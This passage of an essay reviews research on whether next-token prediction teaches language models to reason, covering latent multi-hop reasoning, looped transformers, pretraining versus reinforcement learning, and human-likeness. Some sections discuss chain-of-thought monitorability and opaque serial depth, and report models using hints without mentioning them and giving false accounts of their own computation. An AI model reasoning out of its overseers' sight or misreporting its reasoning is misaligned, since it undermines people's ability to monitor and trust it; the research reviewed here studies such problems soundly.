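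Putting facts in the prompt avoids the problem of storage, but irrelevant facts there can cause errors. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models can follow "Socrates is human, all humans are mortal" to its conclusion, but tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains distracting premises. A three-layer network that they trained on this kind of problem also guessed at random for a long time, then suddenly reached 100% accuracy. Three layers are therefore enough for two steps with distractions, so the larger models had more than enough depth but hadn't learned to use it this way.

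Pretraining on natural text seems to produce more of this ability than tests with invented facts suggest. According to Balesni and colleagues, Lindsey's team found two-step computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, alongside shortcuts that went straight from the question to the answer. Newer models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on facts they had already learned, with questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?". Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon, but probably few web pages mention the two together.

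| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |

Accuracy still drops sharply with each extra step. Adding a third step reduced Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers by nearly half and Opus 4's by more than three quarters. Progress isn't uniform either, since Opus 4 did better on these questions than its successor, Opus 4.5. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so these figures are a lower bound on what is possible now. The tests used finished models, so they provide little evidence about base models.

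### Running the same layers again

A network could take more silent steps if it had more layers, but more layers usually mean more parameters. A looped transformer instead sends its internal activity through the same layers several times before it produces a token. For example, a 40-layer network that runs its middle 20 layers four times does 100 layers of computation in sequence (20 outside the loop and 80 inside) without adding parameters, though the repeated passes take more computing time.

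Looping also helps when the facts are stored in the wrong order. If the network finds "Hay" in layer 20 and the birthplace is stored in layer 10, it can look up the birthplace on the next pass, provided that "Hay" is in a form the earlier layers can use. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports that a recurrent training method of this kind let networks reuse the same reasoning machinery for different inputs and substantially improved their answers to the two-step questions they had been failing.

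A loop passes on more information than a written token does. Instella-MoE's vocabulary has 128,896 tokens, so choosing one conveys at most 17 bits. A loop passes the whole internal state to the next round, so the network can keep several unfinished possibilities without picking one. However, a chain of thought can be as long as the problem requires, while a network that always loops four times has a fixed depth, so the theorems about fixed depth still apply to it.

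Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a measure from Google DeepMind to compare designs. The measure is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written token. Looping increases this length, but a chain of thought doesn't, however long it is, because every written token restarts the count.

It isn't publicly known whether any leading model works this way. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, but *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) treats this as a rumour. Astra's abilities are therefore weak evidence about looping. If a looped model does reason better without writing anything down, part of the improvement comes from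 the network's design, so next-token prediction may deserve less of the credit.

### Does silent reasoning improve as the loss falls?

If pretraining really pushes networks to reason silently, models that predict better should be better at it.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) compared how well models reason when they aren't allowed to write anything first. Models whose base versions had lower perplexity did better, as did models with certain changes to their architecture. OpenAI is well placed to make this comparison because it has its own records of pretraining loss.

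The following month, draganover collected further evidence and found a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and the silent abilities of the models fine-tuned from them. From this, draganover concluded that better perplexity consistently leads to better silent reasoning.

This is what the argument from prediction implies, and it's some of the best evidence for the learning claim in frontier models. But a correlation doesn't justify "leads to". Developers often lower the loss by building larger networks, which tend to have more layers, and more layers give a model more silent steps whatever its loss. OpenAI's finding that architecture also matters fits the idea that depth has its own effect. A model with a lower loss also tends to know more facts. If it knows each of two facts 90% of the time instead of 70%, it will know both 81% of the time instead of 49%, so its score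 on two-step questions can rise a lot even if it gets no better at combining facts.

The models in draganover's comparison had also all been fine-tuned, and a model that has practised answering questions directly may show more of what it can do. Base models might therefore score lower on the same questions even if they had the same ability.

draganover wants all the leading developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to their "no-CoT time horizon", as OpenAI has done. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Here the model has to answer without a chain of thought. This puts silent reasoning on a scale that people can understand, but human time is a rough guide to the number of steps involved. Someone might spend two minutes trying to remember which year a treaty was signed and another two minutes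 multiplying a pair of four-digit numbers. The first is a single look-up for a network that has stored the date, while the second requires many intermediate results. A model could therefore have a longer time horizon than another because it knows more, even if it can't carry out a longer chain of reasoning.

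## Did prediction or later training teach models to reason in writing?

Models can solve much harder problems if they write out a chain of thought before they answer, but ordinary pretraining never lets them practise this. With the £84 bill split six ways, for example, a model has to predict "14" without first writing out the division.

A base model can therefore learn written reasoning only by imitation. Textbooks, proofs and homework forums contain worked solutions, and a model that predicts them well can produce similar ones. It learns to write out steps in the kinds of text where people do, and about as often. Pretraining never checks whether the steps a model writes for itself lead to the right answer, but reinforcement learning does. Today's reasoning models go through both stages, so it's hard to tell which one taught them to reason in writing.

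### How chain of thought began

Researchers had models write out reasoning steps several years before the first reasoning models. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) summarizes this early work. In 2019, Nazneen Rajani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on human-written explanations so that it would write its own before answering multiple-choice questions about everyday life. This model did better than one trained only on the answers. In 2020, Vered Shwartz and colleagues found that, given some scaffolding, a pretrained model could produce helpful steps without such training. In 2021, Maxwell Nye's team called the written steps a "scratchpad" and found that more capable models needed less help to use one.

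In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues extended the idea to less formal problems under the name "chain of thought". Takeshi Kojima's team then showed that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt was enough to make a model write out its reasoning, without any worked examples. That sentence contains no information about how to solve anything, so the model must already have learned how to write out steps.

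### Why writing out steps helps

Writing out its reasoning gives a model no new facts about the world, but it helps partly because a single forward pass has limited depth. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) offer another reason in *Why think step by step?*, which is that a text usually covers only a few closely related things.

Suppose someone asks about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia gives the capital in its article on France and the climate in its article on Paris, but it may never mention the two together. A model that first writes "The capital of France is Paris" needs to make only two predictions, both of which it has practised many times. If $A$ is the country, $B$ the capital and $C$ the climate, the model is using

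$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

This is correct if the country tells you nothing more about the climate once you know the capital.

Prystawski's team tested the idea on artificial worlds of 100 variables, some of which influenced others. Each training text listed the values of a few neighbouring variables, and 25 pairs of related variables never appeared in the same text. The team trained small transformers on these texts and had them estimate one variable in such a pair from the other. The models' estimates were substantially better when they first wrote out values for other variables. The models usually chose useful variables without being told which to write, and writing out irrelevant ones didn't help. Writing out other values first made little difference when each training text listed nearly all the variables.

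Prediction alone can thus teach a model to write useful intermediate steps. But these training texts were all lists of variables, so adding another variable was always a natural way to continue. People often go straight from a question to its answer when they write, and a model trained on their text will tend to do the same.

### Rewarding a model for thinking first

Zelikman and colleagues argue that almost all text depends on reasoning that the writer left out, so a model could practise on any of it. They trained Mistral 7B, a base model, on ordinary web pages in a new way:

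1. After each token, the model writes several short thoughts about what might come next.
2. It predicts the next few real tokens using each thought. A small added network sets how much weight this prediction gets compared with the prediction made without the thought.
3. A program scores each thought by how likely it made the real tokens, compared with the average for the other thoughts at the same place.
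4. Training makes the thoughts with above-average scores more likely.

The thoughts are text, so this isn't silent reasoning, even if the user never sees them. After training on technical web pages, the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, rose from 5.9% to 10.9%. Its score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose from 36.3% to 47.2%. The model hadn't trained on either test. After training on more varied web text instead, it scored only 8.1% on GSM8K and 42.6% on CommonsenseQA.

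The thoughts barely improved the prediction of an average token. They helped mostly with difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. Zelikman and colleagues point out that thoughts wouldn't help a model that already predicted text perfectly. So the claim that prediction requires reasoning doesn't extend to written reasoning.

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, changed the training text but kept ordinary next-token prediction. They had GPT-4o-mini write out the background knowledge and reasoning behind each passage in a collection of mathematical web pages. They then trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the pages with these thoughts inserted, and compared it on MATH, a test of competition problems, with copies trained on other versions of the text.

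| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 480 million tokens of web pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion different tokens of the same kind | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases of the pages with reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The pages with the missing thoughts inserted | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The large improvement suggests that gaps in the reasoning in ordinary text are a bigger obstacle than the training objective. But GPT-4o-mini is a much stronger model than TinyLlama and has had post-training, so some of the improvement may have come from imitating it. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, which helped less, so imitation probably isn't the whole explanation.

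After first training TinyLlama on thoughts from GPT-4o-mini, Ruan's team also had it write its own. It wrote four thoughts for each passage, and a program picked one at random, with better odds for thoughts that were plausible in themselves and made the passage easier to predict. The researchers trained a fresh copy on the passages with their chosen thoughts, then repeated the process. Scores on MATH rose for at least three rounds, which is harder to explain as imitation of GPT-4o-mini.

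### Turning prediction into a reinforcement learning problem

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong, Dong and colleagues made written reasoning part of the prediction task. The model read the start of a text, wrote a chain of thought and then predicted the next token. It got a reward of 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. The team trained it on competition maths problems and solutions, using only tokens that were hard for a smaller model to predict.

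On the hardest tokens, the trained model was right 23.8% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the original model predicting in the ordinary way. The original model was right only 1.4% of the time when it had to reason first, so it had to learn to reason about the next token. The training also raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, from 68.9% to 71.1%.

The team also trained the original model further on the same text with ordinary next-token prediction. Its score on a set of reasoning questions fell from 51.2% to 10.7%. This may be because published solutions are short and polished, so the model unlearned its habit of working through problems at length. The original model had already learned to reason from examples written by a stronger model, so the experiment doesn't show that this method can teach a base model to reason.

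Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, started from a base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and rewarded each thought by how much it helped:

$$r = \log p(x \mid \text{text, thought}) - \log \bar{p}(x \mid \text{text})$$

Here $x$ is the true next token, and $\bar{p}$ comes from a slightly older, averaged copy of the model that predicts without the thought. If a thought raises the probability of "14" from 5% to 90%, the reward is $\log_2 18$, or about 4.2 bits. On average, the reward equals the reduction in loss, so the model learns to write thoughts that improve its predictions.

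This raised the model's average score on maths and science tests from 30.3% to 36.0%. Ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9%. After identical post-training, the model trained to think still scored higher, at 42.5% against 39.9%. Before post-training, its lead in mathematics was only about one point (31.7% against 30.8%). Most of the difference came from science and general knowledge, partly because ordinary training had made the model worse at some of those tests.

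The strongest argument for this kind of training is that it can use almost any text, because the text itself supplies the answers. Reinforcement learning usually needs problems with known answers, which are scarce outside mathematics and programming. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) makes a similar argument for rewarding a model when it correctly predicts the next whole segment of a text.

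However, Zelikman's, Dong's and Hatamizadeh's teams all started from networks that had already been through ordinary pretraining. A network with random parameters can't write a thought worth rewarding, so it probably needs ordinary prediction first to learn the language and at least some reasoning. Writing a thought for every token also takes far more computation than ordinary training, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that their method still did better when they gave ordinary training 35 times as much data to compensate.

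### Can base models already solve the problems?

Most reasoning models learn from problems whose answers a program can check. To test whether this training adds new abilities, researchers often measure pass@k, the share of problems a model gets right in at least one of $k$ attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

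This can happen because large differences in reliability barely affect the score when a model gets many attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts ($1 - 0.98^{256}$). A trained model that always solves it scores only slightly higher. If training has also made that model's answers less varied, it may never produce the approach needed for some other problem.

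A model might also reach the right answer by luck. Yue's team checked this by reading the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one solution had valid reasoning. The team concludes that reinforcement learning makes good solutions more likely but doesn't produce fundamentally new ones.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this with 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model answered correctly only after reinforcement learning. The base model was right in 23.5% of single attempts at these problems and solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

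So the base models had already learned much of what they needed from pretraining and any midtraining. But reliability is part of being able to reason. If a student solves a problem once in 50 attempts and can't tell which attempt was right, we wouldn't say the student knows how to solve it. Pass@k doesn't measure whether a model can recognize a good solution, because a program does the checking.

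### Better answers without more training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, obtained better answers from base models without an answer key. Their method, power sampling, favours whole answers that have a high probability under the model. It raises each answer's probability to the fourth power, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Power sampling can favor an opening that leads to one likely answer over a more likely opening that leads to several less likely answers. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and another leads to two answers with 30% each. Choosing the most likely token at each step would select the second opening, which has a total probability of 60%. Raising the three answers' probabilities to the fourth power gives the first opening 61% of the new total.

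Nobody can list all possible answers, so the program approximates this by rewriting:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random place in the answer so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares how likely the model finds the two versions and keeps one. It usually keeps the likelier version, but not always.
4. After ten rewrites, the model adds the next block.

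Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on 500 MATH problems from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the 78.5% that reinforcement learning achieved. On a programming test, power sampling scored 57.3%, compared with 53.7% for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Power sampling used almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Much of the improvement on MATH, though, came from lowering the temperature setting, which makes likely tokens even likelier. This raised the score to 69.0% without any rewriting, and the full method added only 5.8 points to that.

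Power sampling also worked less well on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried it on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and found no consistent improvement for either of two Qwen base models. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

To find the source of the improvement, the team then had both models process the text so far at each step. The base model wrote the next token unless the two models' most likely tokens differed, in which case the program used the trained model's choice. The program made this substitution for only about 4% of tokens, but it raised the score to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the improvement from reinforcement learning.

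The base model could therefore carry out most of the steps but often chose poorly what to do next. This partly supports Yue and colleagues. But knowing what to do next is a large part of solving a difficult problem, and here the base model needed the trained model to make those choices. Using the base model's own most likely token in the same places gave only 14.7%.

### When imitation copies the wrong habit

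Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied a case where we can follow exactly what each stage of training contributes. The task is to say whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. As in Michaud and colleagues' artificial task, a network that ignores a single bit can only guess. But the task is easy if you write down after each bit whether the count so far is odd or even.

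These steps appeared in 25% of the training examples, and the rest gave only the answer. After about ten million examples, transformers trained to predict the next token still did no better than chance when they always chose the most likely token.

The models had in fact learned the method. When the researchers drew tokens according to a model's probabilities, it wrote out the steps about 25% of the time and then got the answer right. Otherwise it guessed, and half of its guesses were right, which made its overall accuracy 62.5%.

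The model usually skipped the steps because the training text usually skipped them. Let $p$ be the share of examples with steps. In those examples, the first symbol of the answer always matches the first bit. In a short answer it matches half the time, by chance. Once the model has written a symbol that matches, it is therefore more likely to continue than to stop only if

$$p > \frac{1-p}{2}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \frac{1}{3}$$

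The researchers saw the same threshold in real transformers, which succeeded when more than about a third of the examples showed the steps.

Reinforcement learning solved the problem quickly. In its simplest version, the model writes many answers and trains only on the correct ones. Written-out answers are always correct and guesses are correct half the time, so each round doubles the odds that the model writes out the steps. A share of 25% rises to 40% after one round, above the threshold. A share of 1% would need six rounds. The researchers proved this for a simplified model, and transformers improved to 100% in practice.

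Next-token prediction can eventually train a model to find the answer for strings of 11 or 12 bits without written steps, but the number of examples needed becomes unreasonable as the strings get longer. A transformer of ordinary depth could compute the answer for all 50 bits, so the obstacle is learning how to do it.

Pretraining still had to teach the method first. When only 10% of the pretraining examples for seven-digit multiplication showed the steps, the model never learned to follow them, so reinforcement learning had no skill to strengthen. Reinforcement learning worked with five-digit numbers and steps in 25% of the examples. The accuracy of the model's most likely answers then rose from almost zero, so someone who looked only at those answers might have concluded that reinforcement learning had taught the model to multiply.

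The same happened to some extent with a pretrained Llama model and school maths problems. Tsilivis and colleagues fine-tuned it on a version of GSM8K in which only 5% of the examples showed the working. Its score levelled off below that of a model trained on full solutions. Reinforcement learning quickly raised it to that level and then higher. By the end, the model's solutions no longer looked like the fine-tuning examples, and they think it was probably drawing on its original pretraining.

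### Can reinforcement learning add new skills?

The usual kind of reinforcement learning can't learn directly from a problem that the model never solves. The popular algorithm GRPO has the model make a group of attempts and gives attempt $i$ the score

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\bar{r}$ the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ the spread of the rewards and $\epsilon$ a small number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every score is zero and the problem has no effect on training.

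*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the dispute, cites a proof that no reinforcement learning method of this kind can make progress if the base model can't generate any correct answers. But a language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so in practice the limit depends on whether a correct answer turns up in a feasible number of attempts. Practice on one problem might also raise the success rate on a harder one from one in a billion attempts to one in a thousand, so reinforcement learning could build up new skills gradually.

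*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found evidence for this in artificial reasoning tasks where the researchers controlled all the training data. Reinforcement learning let models solve problems they had failed even with 128 attempts, but only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the new tasks were difficult but within reach.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) experimented with real models. They looked for problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, gave it worked solutions to a few of them, then used reinforcement learning. They repeated the process twice. On average, the share of test problems the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it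 by 0.5. But a teacher model wrote the worked solutions, so the new skills didn't come from rewards alone.

Longer training may help too. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that a model's early improvement was mostly in formatting its answers. When progress seemed to have stopped, the researchers trained it for another 2,000 steps, and its accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even when they ignored formatting. They count this as a modest improvement in reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model could solve problems that were previously out of reach.

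These experiments used much smaller models than the ones that prove new theorems. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss but very different test scores. To tell how much of that difference was a new ability, we would need to know what GPT-4o can do in hundreds of attempts.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A chain of thought can help a model without accurately describing how it reached its answer. The steps clearly matter in the 50-bit task, because the model answers correctly with them but guesses without them. The content of the steps also mattered in Prystawski and colleagues' experiment, where irrelevant steps didn't help.

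Other text can help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. When Zhang's team made the base model begin every answer with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, its AIME score rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. The word contains no information about the problem. Perhaps it made the model continue in the style of more careful writers. The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But when Zhang's team inserted such words into the base model's answers by fixed rules, they didn't get the same improvement.

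A model can also give a right answer after invalid reasoning. When Yue's team read solutions from the trained model, they found no valid chain of thought for 2 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had answered correctly. The model may have guessed, or worked out something it didn't write down.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested more directly for influences that models don't mention in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers made models mention hints more often at first, but the rate soon levelled off.

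Written reasoning is more likely to reflect a model's real computation when the model couldn't have found the answer without writing out the steps. For example, a model may need the intermediate results to finish a long calculation. But it can follow a hint without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the hint to use it. The result with hints therefore doesn't mean that most written reasoning is fake.

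Neither pretraining nor later training requires a model's written reasoning to describe its computation accurately. People who publish solutions usually tidy them up and leave out how they found them, so imitating those solutions doesn't teach a model to report its own computation. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a right answer regardless of the reasoning written before it. Methods that reward thoughts for improving prediction don't require accuracy either, and Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know whether their model's thoughts reflect its internal processing. The problem may grow as pretraining improves, because models with lower loss also tend to be better at silent reasoning, and a model doesn't have to write down what it can work out silently.

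## Do language models reason the way people do?

A model can solve the same problem as a person, and even give the same explanation, while working out the answer in a very different way. So right answers are weak evidence that models reason the way people do. We can learn more from which problems a model gets wrong, what mistakes it makes and what happens inside the network.

### Learning from everybody's text

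Someone learning to add needs only one method that works, but a language model has to predict what many different people wrote, including their mistakes.

Training favours skills that are often useful for predicting text, so a network may learn the common version of a task but very little of a rare version. A person who understood the common version could usually do both.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argue that we should study language models as biologists study animals, by asking what problem shaped them. For example, Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. Training shapes language models to predict internet text ("autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction), so the researchers expected them to do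 better when a task is common or the correct answer is likely text, even where probability should make no difference.

### Why "owl" becomes "own"

Rot-13 is a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. People use it on internet forums to hide spoilers. Decoding it is mechanical and works the same way whatever the message is about.

GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13% of sentences made of unlikely word sequences. To make the unlikely sentences, McCoy's team replaced words in the ordinary ones with improbable words of the same length and then shuffled them. This left about the same number of letters to decode. GPT-4 showed the same pattern on other tasks:

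| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

The mistakes suggest a reason. When the right answer was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 wrote "own". By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{code}) \propto P(\text{code} \mid \text{answer})\,P(\text{answer})$$

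Only one answer fits the coded text exactly, so a perfect decoder could ignore the last term, but a model that is unsure of the cipher can't. If it treats the coded letters as 20 times more likely to stand for "owl" than for "own", but "own" is 1,000 times more likely than "owl" to end the sentence, it will give "own" 50 times the probability of "owl".

GPT-4 also did better on more common versions of a task. It decoded 82% of messages when the cipher shifted each letter by one place and 76% when it shifted them by three, but only 2% when it shifted them by two. Writers often use a shift of one to explain this kind of cipher, and Julius Caesar used a shift of three. GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order. It sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order, both of which are common in text.

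A person who can shift letters by one and by three can also shift them by two. GPT-4 did worse with shifts of two, so it apparently hadn't learned a general procedure, or couldn't apply it without writing out the steps. Asking for written steps raised its accuracy, but it still did worse with shifts of two than with one or three.

McCoy and colleagues didn't test people, but they expect that people would show the same effects less strongly. Some evidence suggests that people "correct" unlikely sentences. For example, readers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often understand that the daughter received the candle. A tired proofreader might well read "owl" as "own", but it's much harder to imagine someone who can manage a shift of three but not a shift of two.

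### Does training to reason remove the pattern?

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did far better on the rare tasks. When asked to join the *second* letters of a list of words, for example, GPT-4 was right 3% of the time and o1-preview 99.9%.

The probability of the answer still affected o1-preview's accuracy, which ranged on the cipher task from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Some effects of task rarity also returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that the model had to compare later letters, it was again better at sorting alphabetically than in reverse. The model was nearly perfect with both first and second letters, but it used far more tokens for second letters.

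Reinforcement learning therefore weakened the habits the model had learned from next-token prediction but didn't remove them. McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The model may still lean towards likely text as it writes its chain of thought, or it may prefer a line of reasoning because it leads to a plausible-sounding answer. People also need longer for unfamiliar tasks, so needing longer doesn't by itself make a model unlike a person.

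These experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how strong the effect is in current models. A model that gets every cipher right would show no difference in accuracy. Researchers would have to find harder versions or count tokens, as they did with o1-preview.

### Adding without carrying

Researchers can compare methods more directly by looking inside a network. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer immediately. They found two calculations running in parallel:

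1. One estimates the size of the answer. It combines "near 36" with "near 60" and arrives at "near 92".
2. The other finds the last digit exactly. It combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrives at "ends in 5".

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it gave the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

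Part of the network's real method is to recall memorized sums of one-digit numbers, as many people do, but it doesn't carry. Carrying means finishing one column before starting the next, so the parallel method suits a network with a fixed number of layers.

Other models also add in ways people aren't usually taught. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase, and add by manipulating it. Height along the helix shows roughly how large a number is, and the angle around it shows where the number falls within a turn. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a network that adds on several circles at once, much as we add hours on a clock face. The network works out the remainders the answer leaves when divided by different numbers, and enough of these remainders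 together identify the answer. For 6 + 8, the remainder is 0 when dividing by 2, and 4 when dividing by 5 or 10.

Claude also uses its unusual method of addition outside exam questions. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" became active when the model read academic references. In one, it had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. So the network reuses a skill in very different texts, which supports the learning claim, even though the method is evidence against the likeness claim.

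The false explanation is weaker evidence of a difference between models and people. As Lindsey and colleagues point out, the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to add. People also misreport their own reasons. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, but they said they chose it for its quality and almost never mentioned its position.

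Some of Claude's other internal steps look much more like a person's. In one test, researchers described a pregnant woman with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances". Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although nobody had mentioned the condition. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about a loss of appetite instead, which fits a bile duct problem, another diagnosis it had represented. A doctor would also go from symptoms to possible diagnoses, and from there to the next question.

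This was a textbook case, and the researchers warn that the model also uses many rules of thumb in parallel, some of them medically dubious. But it suggests where we might expect models to reason like people. The symptoms of pre-eclampsia occur together because one condition causes them, so representing the condition is an efficient way for a doctor or a network to predict them. Addition, however, can be done efficiently in many ways, so there is no particular reason for a network to learn the ones people use.

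### Matching the brain

Neuroscientists have found similarities between language models and the brain. In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues used the internal activity of 43 models to predict recordings of people's brain activity as they read or listened to language. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better. In some recordings, the best model accounted for nearly all the variation that wasn't noise. The following year, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported on nine epilepsy patients who listened to a podcast with electrodes in their brains. The patients' brain activity carried information about the next word before they heard it, and responded afterwards to how surprising it was.

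People seem to predict words as they listen, but a match between a model and brain activity doesn't show that the model reasons like a person. The N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word, tends to be stronger when the word is unexpected. *Linguistics and human brain* notes that even models based on counts of short word sequences reliably predict the N400, and nobody thinks those models reason.

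*Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* offers another explanation for the similarity. Training on prediction may lead a network to discover useful features of language that the brain also represents, whether or not the brain learned them by predicting. The comparison also has a statistical problem, because a larger network may fit the recordings better simply because it supplies more numbers from which to predict them. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) describes a similar effect in research on reading times, where untrained networks achieve much of the fit of trained networks of the same size.

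### Why better predictors can be worse models of readers

Reading times allow a more exact comparison. Psychologists call a model's loss on one word "surprisal". The time people take to read a word rises roughly linearly with its surprisal, so each halving of the word's probability adds about the same amount of time. Researchers have found that surprisal predicts reading times in eleven languages.

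*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found that larger models were less useful than smaller ones for predicting how long people take to read each word. If people and models predicted text in the same way, better models should match readers better. Oh and Schuler tested 17 models from three families, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read stories at their own pace, and eye movements from 10 people who read newspaper editorials. They first predicted reading times from simple facts such as word length, then measured how much the prediction improved when they added a model's surprisal, which is how improbable each word was according to the model. In all three families, the smallest model improved the prediction most, and each larger one improved it less.

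Predictions based on the larger models tended to underestimate how long people spend on nouns, adjectives and especially names. After "the Russian composer Modest", for example, a large model may give "Mussorgsky" a probability close to 1, while many readers will slow down. Oh and Schuler attribute the difference to the models' training on more text than a person could read in a lifetime. GPT-3 Ada had the same advantage over people when guessing tokens.

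*Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) supports this explanation. Most of the models matched human readers best after about two billion tokens of training, then matched them less well as training continued. Instella-MoE was trained on about 3,500 times that many tokens.

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues replied that these studies had looked only at the final layer. They examined the predictions 21 models would make if stopped at earlier layers, and found that the inner layers of large models matched people at least as well as small models did. The best layer depended on the measure. In one set of stories, layers in the second fifth of the network predicted reading times over three times as well as layers in the last fifth. When people instead had to choose which of two words could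 come next, a slower task, the last fifth did best.

This is a good reply to the claim that large models contain nothing like a human reader. But as *The Depth of a Prediction* points out, the researchers chose the best layer for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data. With up to 64 layers to choose from, one may fit the data well partly by chance.

Even a model with the right expectations would miss how people recover from misreading a sentence. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", readers take "raced" as the main verb, then reach "fell" and have to start again. Oh and Schuler cite experiments in which people slowed down far more at such points than the models' surprisal predicted. Readers seem to spend the extra time repairing their interpretation, which is a different task from predicting the next word.

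### Do people think in words?

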